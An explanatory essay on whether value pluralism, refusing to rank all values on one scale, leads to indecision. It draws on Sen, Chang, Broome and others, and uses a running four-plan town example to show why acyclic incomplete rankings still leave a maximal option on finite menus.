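# Does refusing to put all values on one scale lead to indecision?

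## What does it mean to refuse a single scale, and what would count as indecision?

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, none of them reducible to another or to a common one. Value monism is the opposite view, that there is only one. A monist can still care about friendship, knowledge and beauty, but holds that they matter because each contributes to some further thing, such as pleasure or well-being. A natural way for a monist to choose is to estimate how much of that thing each option would bring and take the option that brings the most. The estimate is a scalar, a single number that sums up how good an option is overall. Because pluralists deny that all values rest on a single one, many see no reason to expect a scalar. The standing worry about pluralism is that, without a scalar, a person will sometimes have no rational way to choose.

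Nearly everyone accepts that many different things are good, so the disagreement is about foundations. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought that many kinds of things are valuable because they all have one simple property, goodness, in varying amounts. W. D. Ross listed several basic duties and held that they have nothing in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) classifies Moore as a foundational monist and Ross as a foundational pluralist. Pluralism also differs from relativism, because a pluralist can think that liberty and friendship are both really valuable and that anyone who denies it is mistaken.

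Part of the case for pluralism comes from regret. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that someone can choose rightly and still reasonably regret what they gave up, which is odd if they simply took the larger amount of one thing. Thomas Hurka replied that monists can make sense of regret too. Suppose a person can give five units of pleasure to one friend or ten to another. Giving the ten is right, but the person can still regret that the first friend goes without. The monist cannot easily explain regret at a moral loss, because on this kind of theory only total pleasure counts morally. Hurka's reply leaves monism defensible, but with a thinner account of regret than Stocker and Williams wanted.

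### Incommensurable values and unranked options

The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry. Greek mathematicians found that no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. The two lengths have no common measure, but the diagonal is still longer. Values can also be ranked without a common unit. In *Reason and Justice*, the economist Amartya Sen (2016) gives the example of someone who loves bananas and hates apples. That person does not need a shared unit of fruit value to choose the banana. Williams thought it baseless to assume that people can weigh two considerations only in terms of a third that both share. He pointed out that people weigh beauty against cost without treating either as a form of the other.

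A person can even rank every option while refusing any exchange rate between values. James Griffin described a relation he called trumping, in which any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. A council that let housing trump wildlife would compare building plans on housing first and consider wildlife only to break ties. It could rank every pair of plans, although no amount of wildlife would make up for the loss of one house.

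If a person cannot rank two options, even as equal, then no single scale fits their judgements. A single scale gives every option a number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Refusing a single scale makes unranked options possible, but they arise only if something else about the values, or about the person weighing them, prevents a ranking.

Writers in this field use "incommensurable" in conflicting ways. Joseph Raz, whose 1986 work set off the contemporary debate, used it interchangeably with "incomparable". Ruth Chang reserves it for items that cannot be measured against each other in units on any scale. Henrik Andersson and Anders Herlitz, in their 2022 edited collection *Value Incommensurability*, use "incommensurability" for hard comparisons of every sort. It is clearest to call values incommensurable when they share no common measure, and to call two options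 unranked when the person choosing judges neither to be at least as good as the other.

### Four plans for one site

A town must choose one of four plans for a piece of land. It cares about two values, housing and wildlife, and its surveyors have scored each plan on both.

| Plan | Housing | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

The town accepts the scores but will not say how many points of wildlife a point of housing is worth. It ranks one plan above another only when the first is at least as good on both values and better on at least one, a rule called dominance.

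The remaining terms build on a single judgement, "at least as good as", which decision theorists write as ≽. In the table below, S is the menu, x, y and z are options, and vᵢ(x) is the score of option x on value i.

| Term | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | the set of options actually available in a given decision | S |
| At least as good as | the basic comparison | x ≽ y |
| Strictly better | x is at least as good as y, but the reverse does not hold | x ≻ y: x ≽ y and not y ≽ x |
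| Equally good | each is at least as good as the other | x ∼ y: x ≽ y and y ≽ x |
| Unranked | neither is at least as good as the other | x ∥ y: not x ≽ y and not y ≽ x |
| Complete ranking | no pair is unranked | for all x, y: x ≽ y or y ≽ x |
| Transitive ranking | if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z | x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z |
| Acyclic ranking | no chain of strict betterness leads back to its starting point | never x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … ≻ xₙ ≻ x₁ |
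| Best option | at least as good as every option on the menu | x in S with x ≽ y for every y in S |
| Maximal option | no option on the menu is strictly better | x in S with no y in S such that y ≻ x |
| Dominance | at least as good on every value and better on at least one | vᵢ(x) ≥ vᵢ(y) for every i, and vⱼ(x) > vⱼ(y) for some j |
| Admissible set | the options that a stated decision rule permits | C(S), a subset of S |

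Of the six possible pairs among the four plans, only C and D can be ranked. C beats D because it scores 4 on both values and D scores 3. The other five pairs are unranked because each includes A or B. A has the most housing and the least wildlife of the four plans, and B has the least housing and the most wildlife. The ranking is therefore incomplete, but it is transitive and acyclic. It is transitive because if one plan scores at least as high as a second on both values, and the second scores at least as high as a third, then the first scores at least as high as the third. It is acyclic because each step up a chain of strictly better plans raises at least one score and lowers neither, so the chain can't return to its starting point.

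None of the four plans is best. To be best, A would have to be at least as good as B, which it is not, and each of the other three fails in a similar way. A, B and C are maximal, because D is the only plan that another plan beats. Every best option is also maximal. When the ranking is complete, every maximal option is also best, so people used to complete rankings can easily confuse the two. Sen thinks the difference is central to ethical argument as well as to mathematics, since many writers on ethics assume that reasoning about a choice is unfinished until it has found a best option.

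Dominance is a very cautious way to rank. An imaginary plan that scores 9 on both values neither dominates plan A nor is dominated by it, but almost anyone who cares at all about wildlife would give up one point of housing for nine of wildlife. A pluralist can accept that trade without adopting an exchange rate for all cases, and most real pluralists would. Because the town ranks only by dominance, it leaves more pairs unranked than pluralism requires.

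Chang, by contrast, questions whether dominance always holds. She argues that values can form wholes in which balance matters. A life with more pleasure and everything else unchanged may then be no better overall, because the pleasure is out of proportion. The town can safely rank its options by dominance only if housing and wildlife do not interact in this way.

### Why unranked does not mean equally good

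It is tempting to say that A and B must be equal, since neither is better. The small-improvement argument shows that they need not be. Suppose the architects find room for a few more homes and raise plan A to A+, which scores 10.5 on housing and still 0 on wildlife. The argument then has three premises:

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

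If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, just as a rod longer than one of two equal rods is longer than the other. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts the third premise. So A and B are not equally good, and since neither is better by the first premise, they are unranked.

If a town did use a single scale, and counted one point of housing as worth one of wildlife, A and B would tie at 10 and the extra half point would put A+ ahead. The slightest improvement to either option breaks a tie, whereas unranked options can stay unranked even after one of them improves a good deal.

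The argument was originally about preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. In the 1980s Raz, Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to value, and Chang later named it. Raz's example was a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where making the legal career slightly better would not make it the better choice. Andersson and Herlitz compare a week in Iceland with a week in Seoul, where a better meal on the flight to Reykjavik would not settle the choice. In a classroom exercise from Gray's *Optimization and Maximization*, someone cannot rank saving a life against winning either of two sums of money, but ranks the larger sum above the smaller. No option is best, but saving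 the life and winning the larger sum are both maximal.

There is little dispute about the logic, so whether the argument succeeds depends mainly on its premises. In the town's case, the third premise is true by the town's own rule. In the careers case, it rests on a judgement that a small improvement in a lawyer's prospects would not settle the question. A sceptic can reply that perhaps it would, and that the person choosing just cannot tell.

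### Four explanations of unranked options

Philosophers have proposed four main accounts of such cases. Raz holds that the options are incomparable, meaning that they do not stand in any positive relation of value. Chang holds that they are comparable because they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. John Broome holds that it is vague which is better, much as it can be vague which of two colours is redder. There are several acceptable ways of making "better" precise, some of which rank one option higher and some the other, and none of them is the single right one. Donald Regan holds that one option is better or the two are exactly equal, and that people do not know which.

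Chang's main argument against incomparability starts by comparing Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and it would be strange to call them equal. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, that begins with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. She thinks that one small step in quality cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so she works back up the series and concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Several philosophers have questioned the argument. Its form also gives grounds for caution, because the same kind of reasoning, in which no single small step makes a difference, can be used to show that one grain of sand is a heap.

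Broome once gave a general argument that vagueness is incompatible with both incomparability and parity. It relied on what he called the collapsing principle. Under this principle, if one direction of a comparison is definitely false and the other is merely doubtful, the doubtful one is definitely true. A zone of real incomparability would have blurred edges, where one direction would be definitely false and the other doubtful. The principle rules out such edges, so there can be no such zone.

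Luke Elson found a counterexample to the principle in his own taste in holidays. He prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and size makes no other difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. So Ireland is definitely not a better destination for him than France, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Broome accepts that the example shows the principle does not always hold. He calls the preference highly contrived and suspects that the principle still holds in common cases, but his argument now relies more on how well vagueness accounts for a series of choices.

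In the same volume Chang raises a different objection to vagueness. If it is vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald, people can settle the question by stipulating that he is. But if someone cannot rank a career in banking against one in interior design, stipulating that banking is better leaves the question as open as before. Defenders of vagueness have attributed this to the anxiety that surrounds large decisions. Chang argues that stipulation also fails when little is at stake, as when a teacher decides which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. The example weakens the appeal to anxiety, but it will persuade only those who share her sense that the question stays open, and a committed defender of vagueness may not.

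The town doesn't need to settle this dispute to know its own judgements. On all four accounts, it ranks C above D and ranks nothing else. The accounts do differ on whether further inquiry could help. Sen calls incompleteness tentative when more information or reflection is still to come, and assertive when the reasoning is finished and has left a pair unranked. His example of assertive incompleteness is Ashraf, who can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Ashraf may think as hard as anyone can and conclude that neither rescue is at least as good as the other. He may still be sure that losing Nineveh is better than losing the whole of Syria. If Regan is right, all incompleteness is tentative in principle, though some of it may remain after every deadline has passed.

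### Three things people call indecision

Someone who says that pluralism leads to indecision may have any of three complaints in mind, and the answer may differ for each.

The most serious complaint is that no option is admissible, so the agent violates its own standards whatever it does. Whether this happens depends on the decision rule as well as the values. Standard rational choice theory, as Andersson and Herlitz describe it, counts a choice as rational only if the option chosen is best. Under that rule the town's admissible set is empty, so it cannot choose rationally. Sen's rule instead permits any maximal option, so the same scores and ranking give an admissible set containing A, B and C. Whether a menu always contains a maximal option depends on the size of the menu and on whether strict betterness ever forms a cycle.

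A milder complaint is that several options are admissible and nothing selects among them. The town has good reason to reject D, but its ranking doesn't help it choose among the rest. Monists face this situation only when two options tie exactly, and then either choice gives the same total. The town still has to choose between a site full of homes with no wildlife and a site full of wildlife with no homes. Sen grants that reasoning alone cannot pick one maximal, or unbeaten, option over another, but he sees nothing to regret in that freedom. Chang doubts that being unbeaten is enough to justify choosing an option, and thinks the person choosing can supply the missing justification by committing to one.

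Indecision can also mean actually putting off a choice. Whether an agent does this is a question about behaviour, which no definition of admissibility can settle. A council with three permissible plans may vote for one the same evening or argue for ten years. The traditional example is Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks. In the usual version, the ass thought the stacks equally good. Sen prefers to suppose that one stack probably was better, but the ass could not work out which. It died trying to identify the best option, though either stack was plainly better than starving. Broome agrees that the ass was at fault, because rationality does not require a person to believe that one option is better before taking it.

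Choosers often have to decide before they have finished judging their options, a possibility that Sen (1997) calls "decisional inescapability" in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. Delay also has consequences, which the town can score as it would those of any plan. Suppose the land is derelict and leaving it alone scores 0 on housing and 2 on wildlife. Plans B, C and D all dominate that, so a town that puts off the decision because it cannot rank A against B ends up with something it judges worse than three of the available plans. If the land is already a rich meadow that scores 11 on wildlife, leaving it alone dominates B and is a maximal option.

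## When is at least one option sure to be choosable?

Whether the town has an admissible plan depends on whether it must choose a best option or may choose any maximal one. Sen worked out this difference formally in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. He calls looking for a best option "optimising" and looking for a maximal one "maximising", though many economists say "maximise" for both. In his later lecture, he credits the distinction to a 1939 treatise by Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of French mathematicians, who treated unranked pairs as an ordinary part of the theory of ordered sets.

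Gray sets out three of the paper's theorems for students. B(S) is the set of best options on a menu S, and M(S) is the set of maximal ones.

1. Every non-empty finite menu has a maximal option if and only if strict betterness is acyclic.
2. Every best option is maximal. Where B(S) and M(S) differ, either B(S) is empty and M(S) is not, or M(S) contains all the best options and some others besides.
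3. B(S) and M(S) are the same set if the ranking is complete, or if it is transitive and the menu has at least one best option.

The transitive case in the third theorem has a short proof. Let b be a best option and m a maximal one. Since b is best, it is at least as good as m. It cannot be strictly better than m, because m is maximal, so m is at least as good as b. By transitivity, m is then at least as good as everything else on the menu, so m is also a best option. Dominance is transitive, so if a town ranks plans by dominance and one plan is best, every unbeaten plan is also best. Without transitivity, a maximal option may not be best even when a best option exists. In Gray's example, a and b are equally good, b and c are equally good, and a and c are unranked. All three are maximal, but only b is best.

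### The proof for finite menus

The first theorem answers the most serious complaint about pluralism, that an agent might have no admissible option at all. Its proof describes a walk through the menu:

1. Start at any option. If no other option on the menu is strictly better, the starting point is maximal and the walk is over.
2. Otherwise, move to an option that is strictly better, and check again whether anything on the menu is strictly better than that.
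3. The walk never returns to an option it has left, because the steps in between would then form a cycle of strict betterness.
4. On a menu of n options, the walk can therefore take at most n − 1 steps. It has to stop, and it can stop only at a maximal option.

A town that starts at plan D moves to C and stops there, while a town that starts at A or B stays where it is. The walk ends at one maximal option, and which one can depend on the starting point.

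The proof does not require the ranking to be complete. The walk cannot step between two unranked options, but it still stops. The proof does not require transitivity either, but without it the walk could end at an option that is no better than its starting point. For example, if y is better than x and z is better than y, z and x may still be unranked. The walk cannot end at an option worse than its starting point, since that would complete a cycle.

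Cycles break the proof. Suppose the town judged plan P better than Q, Q better than R, and R better than P. The walk would go round the three plans for ever, and a menu of just those three would have no maximal option. A larger menu that contains the cycle may still have one, for example if a fourth plan is better than P, Q and R. This is why the theorem is about every finite menu and not any particular one. *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations* (2022) treats the result as well known and easily proved. It adds that acyclic preferences avoid the usual worry about intransitive preferences, that some finite menu might have no unbeaten option.

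Acyclicity is a weak requirement, and a ranking can meet it even when no assignment of numbers fits its judgements. Suppose a is better than b, b and c are equally good, and c and a are equally good. With only one strict comparison, there is no cycle of strict betterness, and a and c are both maximal. Yet no numbers fit the three judgements, because a would have to equal b. The economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed a stricter condition that excludes this case: if one option is strictly better than another, no chain of "at least as good as" may lead from the worse option back to the better one. Sen (2018), in *The importance of incompleteness*, points out that this condition is weaker than transitivity, except when the ranking is complete. He also thinks it fits naturally with maximising, since it does not presuppose that every pair has a ranking. Acyclicity is enough to guarantee a maximal option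 on a finite menu, but placing the options on a scale later also requires Suzumura's condition.

Rankings may also change with the menu. In another of Gray's examples, a party guest asks for a mango from a bowl of two mangos and two apples. Before he gets it, someone else takes a mango, and he asks for an apple instead, presumably because he does not want to take the last mango. No fixed ranking of fruit explains both requests. The proof still applies to him, because it deals with one menu at a time and requires only that his ranking of that menu has no cycle.

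### Deleting comparisons never empties the maximal set

The walk shows that an incomplete ranking can be good enough. A second result, on which much of the later discussion depends, shows that incompleteness is never what leaves an agent without a maximal option. Suppose someone begins with a ranking and withdraws some of its strict comparisons, leaving the rest alone. Write ≻ for strict betterness before the deletions and ≻′ for strict betterness after them. Then:

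- every option that was maximal under ≻ is still maximal under ≻′;
- if ≻ had no cycle, ≻′ has none.

Both parts hold because every comparison in ≻′ was already in ≻. If an option was maximal under ≻, nothing on the menu was strictly better than it, and deleting comparisons cannot change that. Any cycle in ≻′ would also be a cycle in ≻.

To see this with the four plans, suppose the town at first ranked them on a single scale by adding each plan's two scores. A and B would get 10 points each, C would get 8 and D would get 6. The table gives the results of that ranking, of dominance, and of refusing to compare any of the plans.

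| How the town ranks the plans | Strict comparisons | Best plans | Maximal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds the two scores | A and B each above C and D; C above D | A, B | A, B |
| It uses dominance | C above D | none | A, B, C |
| It compares no plans | none | none | A, B, C, D |

As the town gives up comparisons, the set of best plans shrinks until it is empty, while the set of maximal plans grows. This explains why people can disagree so sharply about whether pluralism leaves an agent stuck. It does if the agent may choose only a best option, because losing a single comparison can leave a menu without one. If the agent may choose any maximal option, losing comparisons can only add to its choices.

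The example works with any positive weights on housing and wildlife, not just equal ones, because a plan that dominates another always gets the higher weighted total. The town could therefore start from any such scale and reach the dominance ranking by deleting comparisons. So any plan that comes top on one of these scales is maximal under dominance.

The result does not guarantee a maximal option if the original ranking had a cycle. Even then, deleting a comparison can make an option maximal but can't stop one from being maximal. If the town withdraws its judgement that P is better than Q, it still judges Q better than R and R better than P, so Q becomes maximal. How to handle a cycle when the agent stands by all of its comparisons is a separate problem, as is whether being maximal is enough to justify a choice.

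In one sense, the agent can treat unranked options as equal and go back to optimising. To do this, it counts x as "at least as good as" y whenever y is not strictly better than x. Every pair then has a ranking, and the best options are exactly the ones that were maximal before. But the revised relation is usually intransitive, so it does not fit on a single scale. In the small-improvement case, plan A would count as equal to B, and B as equal to A+, although A+ is better than A. The town would have the same choosable plans as before, and still no exchange rate between housing and wildlife.

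Economists often infer what people prefer from what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference. As Gray notes, this goes wrong when the chooser is maximising. An economist who sees the town build plan A might conclude that the town ranks A at least as high as B, when it has made no such judgement.

### Buridan's ass and unfinished rankings

The two readings of Buridan's ass differ in whether the ass has a best option. If it thinks the haystacks are equally good, both are best, so even an ass that will accept only the best may eat from either. If it cannot rank them, which is the reading Sen prefers, neither is best, though both are maximal. The demand for a best option explains why the ass starved only on Sen's reading.

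The result about deletion also applies in reverse when incompleteness is tentative, because further inquiry then adds comparisons. If the chooser keeps its earlier judgements and the new ones create no cycle, the maximal set can shrink but cannot become empty, and no option that was inadmissible before becomes admissible. The ass can therefore rule out starving before it knows which stack is larger, though it may later discover that it chose the smaller one. But new information can also overturn an earlier judgement, and then an option that the chooser had ruled out may become admissible again.

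Sen thinks that telling a chooser with a tentative ranking to inquire further evades the question of what to do when the time for inquiry has run out. The chooser may be no more able to reflect further than to gather more information. Sen observes that nobody knows the answer to a mathematical puzzle as soon as they hear it, although some theories of information assume that people know everything that follows logically from what they know.

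When incompleteness is assertive, there is no further ranking to wait for. Sen denies that this means the chooser's reasoning has failed, as some people think. If x and y are unranked, it is definitely false that x is at least as good as y, and definitely false that y is at least as good as x. A critic can insist that an option which is not worse than another must be at least as good as it, but Sen asks for a reason. He argues that making decisions easier is not a good enough reason to require complete rankings, because a person can decide perfectly well by maximising. His reply defends incompleteness as a possible outcome of good reasoning, but it does not establish that any particular pair is unranked. Someone who shares Donald Regan's view that any two options are either equal or one is better could accept the logic and still reject the examples.

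### When the menu is infinite

If we keep moving from one option to a better one and never return to an earlier option, we must eventually stop if the menu is finite. On an infinite menu, we may never stop. Suppose a council may approve any building height below 20 metres and thinks taller is always better. For any permitted height, the height halfway between it and 20 metres is also permitted and is better. So no height is maximal, even though the council has a complete ranking with no cycles. A monist would face the same problem, since the council considers only one value. If the council may also approve 20 metres, that height is best.

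Mathematicians avoid menus like this one by requiring the menu to be compact. When each option has a finite number of numerical scores, a menu is compact if the scores stay within fixed limits and the menu includes its own boundary. The heights up to 20 metres form a compact menu if 20 metres itself is included, but not otherwise.

A compact menu may have no choosable option if the ranking can change abruptly between nearby options. *On the existence of undominated elements of acyclic relations* (Salonen and Vartiainen, 2010) gives an example in which the options are the points of a circle with radius 1, which form a compact menu. For each point, exactly one other point is better, and it lies one unit further clockwise along the circumference. The circumference is 2π, an irrational number, so no whole number of unit steps adds up to a whole number of laps. The ranking therefore has no cycles,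 but no point is choosable because every point has a better one.

A continuity condition excludes this example. It requires that if x is strictly better than y, then x is also strictly better than every option sufficiently close to y. The relation on the circle violates this condition because each point is better than just one other point and not that point's neighbours. The economist Ted Bergstrom proved in *Maximal elements of Acyclic Relations on Compact Sets* (1975) that an acyclic relation satisfying the condition has a maximal element on any compact set.

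The infinite case can be reduced to the finite one. Suppose that no option on a compact menu were maximal, so that for every option there was a strictly better one. For each option x, collect all the options that are worse than x. Each of these collections is an open set by the continuity condition, and together they cover the menu. Because the menu is compact, a finite number of the collections already cover it. Take the finite group of options whose collections these are. Every member of the group lies in one of the collections, so some member of the group is strictly better than it. The group therefore has no maximal member, which is impossible without a cycle, by the walk argument.

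Dominance does not satisfy Bergstrom's condition. A plan that scores 10 on housing and 0 on wildlife dominates one that scores 9 and 0, but not one that scores 9 on housing and even slightly above 0 on wildlife. Quartieri (2021), in *Existence of maximals via right traces*, traces an older theorem that does cover the town to a 1945 article on fixed points by Alexander Doniphan Wallace. Under this theorem, every non-empty compact menu has a maximal option if the ranking is transitive and counts each option as at least as good as itself, and if, for every option, the set of options at least as good as it includes its own boundary. The town's score-by-score comparison meets these conditions. The result about deletion leads to the same conclusion for the town, because some plan on a compact menu has the highest sum of the two scores, and no other plan can dominate it.

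Quartieri also found what the two theorems have in common. He compares two options indirectly, by asking whether everything ranked above one is also ranked above the other, and shows that Wallace's conditions and Bergstrom's both give this indirect comparison the property that Wallace needed. Salonen and Vartiainen used no notion of closeness between options. They considered acyclic rankings in which each option has only finitely many strictly better ones. In such a ranking, a maximal option exists if and only if, from some starting option, every endless chain of improvements contains a shortcut, meaning that an option in the chain has at least two later members ranked above it. The chains on the circle have no shortcuts, because each point has only one point better than it.

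Most real menus are finite or nearly so. A town, for example, can build only whole houses and has a limited budget. Infinite menus still matter, because a critic might otherwise blame incompleteness when such a menu has no choosable option for some other reason. The proof about deleting comparisons doesn't depend on the number of options, so it also holds for infinite menus. If a single scale has a best option on such a menu, any ranking made by deleting some of the scale's comparisons has a maximal option.

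### Games between players with incomplete preferences

So far, each menu has belonged to one agent whose options do not depend on what anyone else does. In a game, the outcome depends on every player's choice. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. The definition changes little when preferences are incomplete. A combination is an equilibrium if no player can reach an outcome they rank strictly higher by changing only their own choice, which means that each player's choice is maximal given the others' choices.

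The economist Sophie Bade (2005), in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, studied games in which some players leave outcomes unranked. Such a game can be turned into an ordinary one by ranking the pairs each player left unranked, while keeping every comparison the player had already made. Bade proved that the equilibria of all the ordinary games that can be produced this way, taken together, are exactly the equilibria of the original game.

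Half of the theorem follows from the result about deletion. If no player has a strictly better move in a completed game, none has one in the original game, where there are fewer strict comparisons. The other half is easiest to see with one player, a finite menu and a transitive ranking. We pick any maximal option and put it at the top of a new ranking, along with any options exactly as good as it. We then remove these from the menu and repeat the process until the menu is empty. The new ranking is complete, and it never places a worse option above a better one, because an option cannot be maximal while a better one remains. Since we could have started with any maximal option, each is best under some completion of the ranking.

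Bade applied the theorem to firms that want both profits and sales. Such a firm may be unable to rank an outcome with higher profits and lower sales against its present position. A review of *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* explains that one can complete the firm's preferences by giving profits and sales each a positive weight and adding them. Models of competition among a few large firms sometimes have no equilibrium, and the reviewer says Bade's approach offers new and interesting solutions to that problem.

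A game can lack an equilibrium even when every player has complete and orderly preferences. Suppose two people each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Each has a best reply to anything the other does, but whichever sides they show, the loser would rather have shown the other side. Game theorists therefore let players choose at random with fixed probabilities, which is called a mixed strategy. John Nash proved that every finite game with scalar payoffs has an equilibrium once mixed strategies are available. If each player has several aims, giving every aim a positive weight produces a scalar game, and any equilibrium of that game is also an equilibrium of the original.

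However, weighting the scores can miss some equilibria. In *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences*, Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho (2025) construct a game in which one player, given the other's choice, can obtain any of three pairs of scores: (4, 4), (3, 6) or (6, 3). No pair dominates another, so the player may settle on (4, 4), which is part of an equilibrium. But no weighting gives (4, 4) the highest total. If the weights on the first and second scores are w and 1 − w, (4, 4) does at least as well as (3, 6) only if w is at least 2/3, and at least as well as (6, 3) only if w is at most 1/3. The same is true of Plan C, since either A or B gets a higher total under any weighting of housing and wildlife.

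Mixed strategies make the difficulty worse. A player who tosses a fair coin between (3, 6) and (6, 3) expects 4.5 on each score, which dominates (4, 4). The equilibrium therefore disappears when players may randomise, which never happens to an equilibrium in a game with scalar payoffs. Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues prove that in finite games, the equilibria that disappear in this way are exactly those that no weighting can find. They recover these equilibria with a different kind of scale. The simplest version subtracts the scores of a reference outcome from those of each outcome and keeps the lower of the two differences. With (4, 4) as the reference, (4, 4) gets 0, while (3, 6) and (6, 3) each get −1, so (4, 4) ranks highest.

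Other theorems prove that an equilibrium exists without completing anyone's preferences. *A Core Existence Theorem for Games Without Ordered Preferences* credits David Gale and Andreu Mas-Colell, and Wayne Shafer and Hugo Sonnenschein, with proofs for players whose preferences may be incomplete and intransitive. Shafer and Sonnenschein's theorem requires convexity, which roughly means that if two options are both better than a third, so is any blend of them. *Complementarity with incomplete preferences* relaxes that requirement for games with complementarity, in which one player doing more gives the others reason to do more. When preferences are complete, the standard conditions for complementarity can secure an equilibrium without randomising. When preferences are only acyclic, those conditions are not enough, so the paper adds one called monotone closure. So although acyclic preferences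 guarantee a single agent a maximal option on any finite menu, they do not by themselves guarantee an equilibrium among several agents.

When equilibria exist, incomplete preferences tend to produce many of them, because players who rank fewer outcomes have fewer reasons to change their choice. Game theorists usually narrow these down by adding tests, such as whether an equilibrium would survive small mistakes by the players. According to the review of Bade's paper, she hints that this approach is less promising here than one might hope.

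## Which rules for admissible options can come out empty?

The proof that every finite menu without cycles has a choosable option applies only to the rule that permits any maximal option. Other rules can exclude every option on the same menu. The table applies four rules to the town's plans, which have these scores on housing and wildlife, in that order: A (10, 0), B (0, 10), C (4, 4) and D (3, 3).

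| Rule | A plan is admissible if | Admissible plans | Can it reject a whole finite menu? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | no other plan beats it on any value | none | yes |
| Threshold | it scores at least 5 on each value | none | yes |
| Maximality | no other plan dominates it | A, B, C | no |
| V-admissibility | it has the highest total under some permissible weighting of the values | A, B | no |

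V-admissibility comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Like maximality, it always leaves the town at least one option when the menu is finite, but it excludes plan C, the better of the two compromises.

### Rules that can reject every option

Under unanimity, a plan is admissible only if it ranks first on both housing and wildlife. A is best on housing and B is best on wildlife, so no plan is admissible. When the town ranks plans by dominance, this rule amounts to requiring a best option, because a plan is at least as good as every other only if none beats it on either value. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Richard Bradley (2015) considers that requirement too strong, since it makes neither option permissible whenever the only two options are unranked relative to each other. He accepts that there may be situations in which no choice is permissible, but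 denies that being unable to compare two options is enough to create one.

Henry Kyburg proposed an even stricter rule for people who are unsure of the probabilities. It admits an option only if the lowest value it might have is at least as high as the highest value any rival might have. We can adapt it to the town by looking at each plan's total under every possible weighting. A's total can fall to 0 while B's can reach 10, and C's total is always 4, so again no plan is admissible. Seamus Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, notes that Kyburg changed his mind after criticism. Bradley keeps the comparison but uses it only to reject options. This rejects D, because its total is always 3 and C's is always 4, but keeps the other three plans. The comparison can't reject every option on a finite menu, because it is never circular.

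Depending on where the town sets it, a threshold can be too high for any plan to pass, or low enough to admit a plan that the town judges worse than another available plan. At 5 points on each value, no plan passes. At 4 points only C passes, and at 3 points C and D both pass, although C dominates D.

Herbert Simon introduced the idea of settling for a satisfactory option, which he called satisficing. Abul Naga and Papi (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set*, model a chooser who goes through a list and takes the first satisfactory option. They assume for simplicity that there is at least one. They then define an option as satisfactory if it is maximal under the chooser's current ranking, so a finite menu always contains one. A chooser who cannot yet compare any options accepts the first on the list. As the chooser learns to rank more pairs, fewer options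 remain satisfactory, until only one is left.

A town that wants to keep a fixed threshold can instead apply it only when some plan passes. Stewart, in *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier*, lists a similar condition, which requires the chooser to take an absolutely satisfactory option whenever the menu contains one. The condition does not apply to menus that contain none, and the town could fall back on maximality in those cases.

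A rule that only rejects options, and never endorses them, can still come out empty. Seamus Bradley's example is a vegetarian who crosses out every dish with meat in it, without implying that the remaining dishes are equally good. In a steakhouse, the vegetarian may cross out the whole menu. Maximality rejects an option only when another on the menu is better, so it always leaves at least one option if the menu is finite and "better than" has no cycles.

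### Why a positive weighting always picks a maximal plan

A plan with the highest total under positive weights is maximal, because any plan that dominated it would have a higher total. More generally, an option is maximal if it gets the highest number from a scalar function, additive or not, that always gives the better of two ranked options the higher number. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, credits Robert Aumann with making this general point in 1962. The function can order unranked pairs in any way.

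So a town that permits every maximal plan can leave the weights unfixed without ruling out any plan that comes first under some positive weighting. A rule that admits every plan that comes first under at least one positive weighting always admits something from a finite menu, since under any such weighting some plan has the highest total.

The weights do have to be positive. Suppose the architects add a plan E that scores 10 on housing and 2 on wildlife. With zero weight on wildlife, A and E get the same total, so the town might pick A even though E dominates it.

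On some infinite menus, however, banning zero weights excludes too much. Suppose the town could have any pair of housing and wildlife scores whose squares add up to no more than 100. The pair (10, 0) is maximal because no other available pair has as much housing. But if wildlife has any weight, some pair with slightly less housing and a little wildlife gets a higher total. Evren avoids both problems by studying preferences in which one option is better than another only if every scalar in a suitable set gives it a higher number. This is stricter than dominance, under which a plan can be better by scoring higher on one value and tying on the rest.

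### How Levi's rule works

Levi (2006) explains his rule in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* with a story about the Iraq War. George and Tony must act together. George ranks staying the course first, a phased withdrawal second and "cut and run" third, and Tony ranks them in the reverse order. They agree on how good each consequence would be but disagree about how likely each is.

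Levi thinks that if George and Tony want to reason together without begging the question, each should stop insisting on his own probabilities and treat both sets as permissible. An option is then admissible only if it is best on at least one permissible evaluation. Levi calls this E-admissibility when the evaluations are expected values. V-admissibility applies the same test to conflicts of value. A single person can also use it, by treating each of their competing values as permissible.

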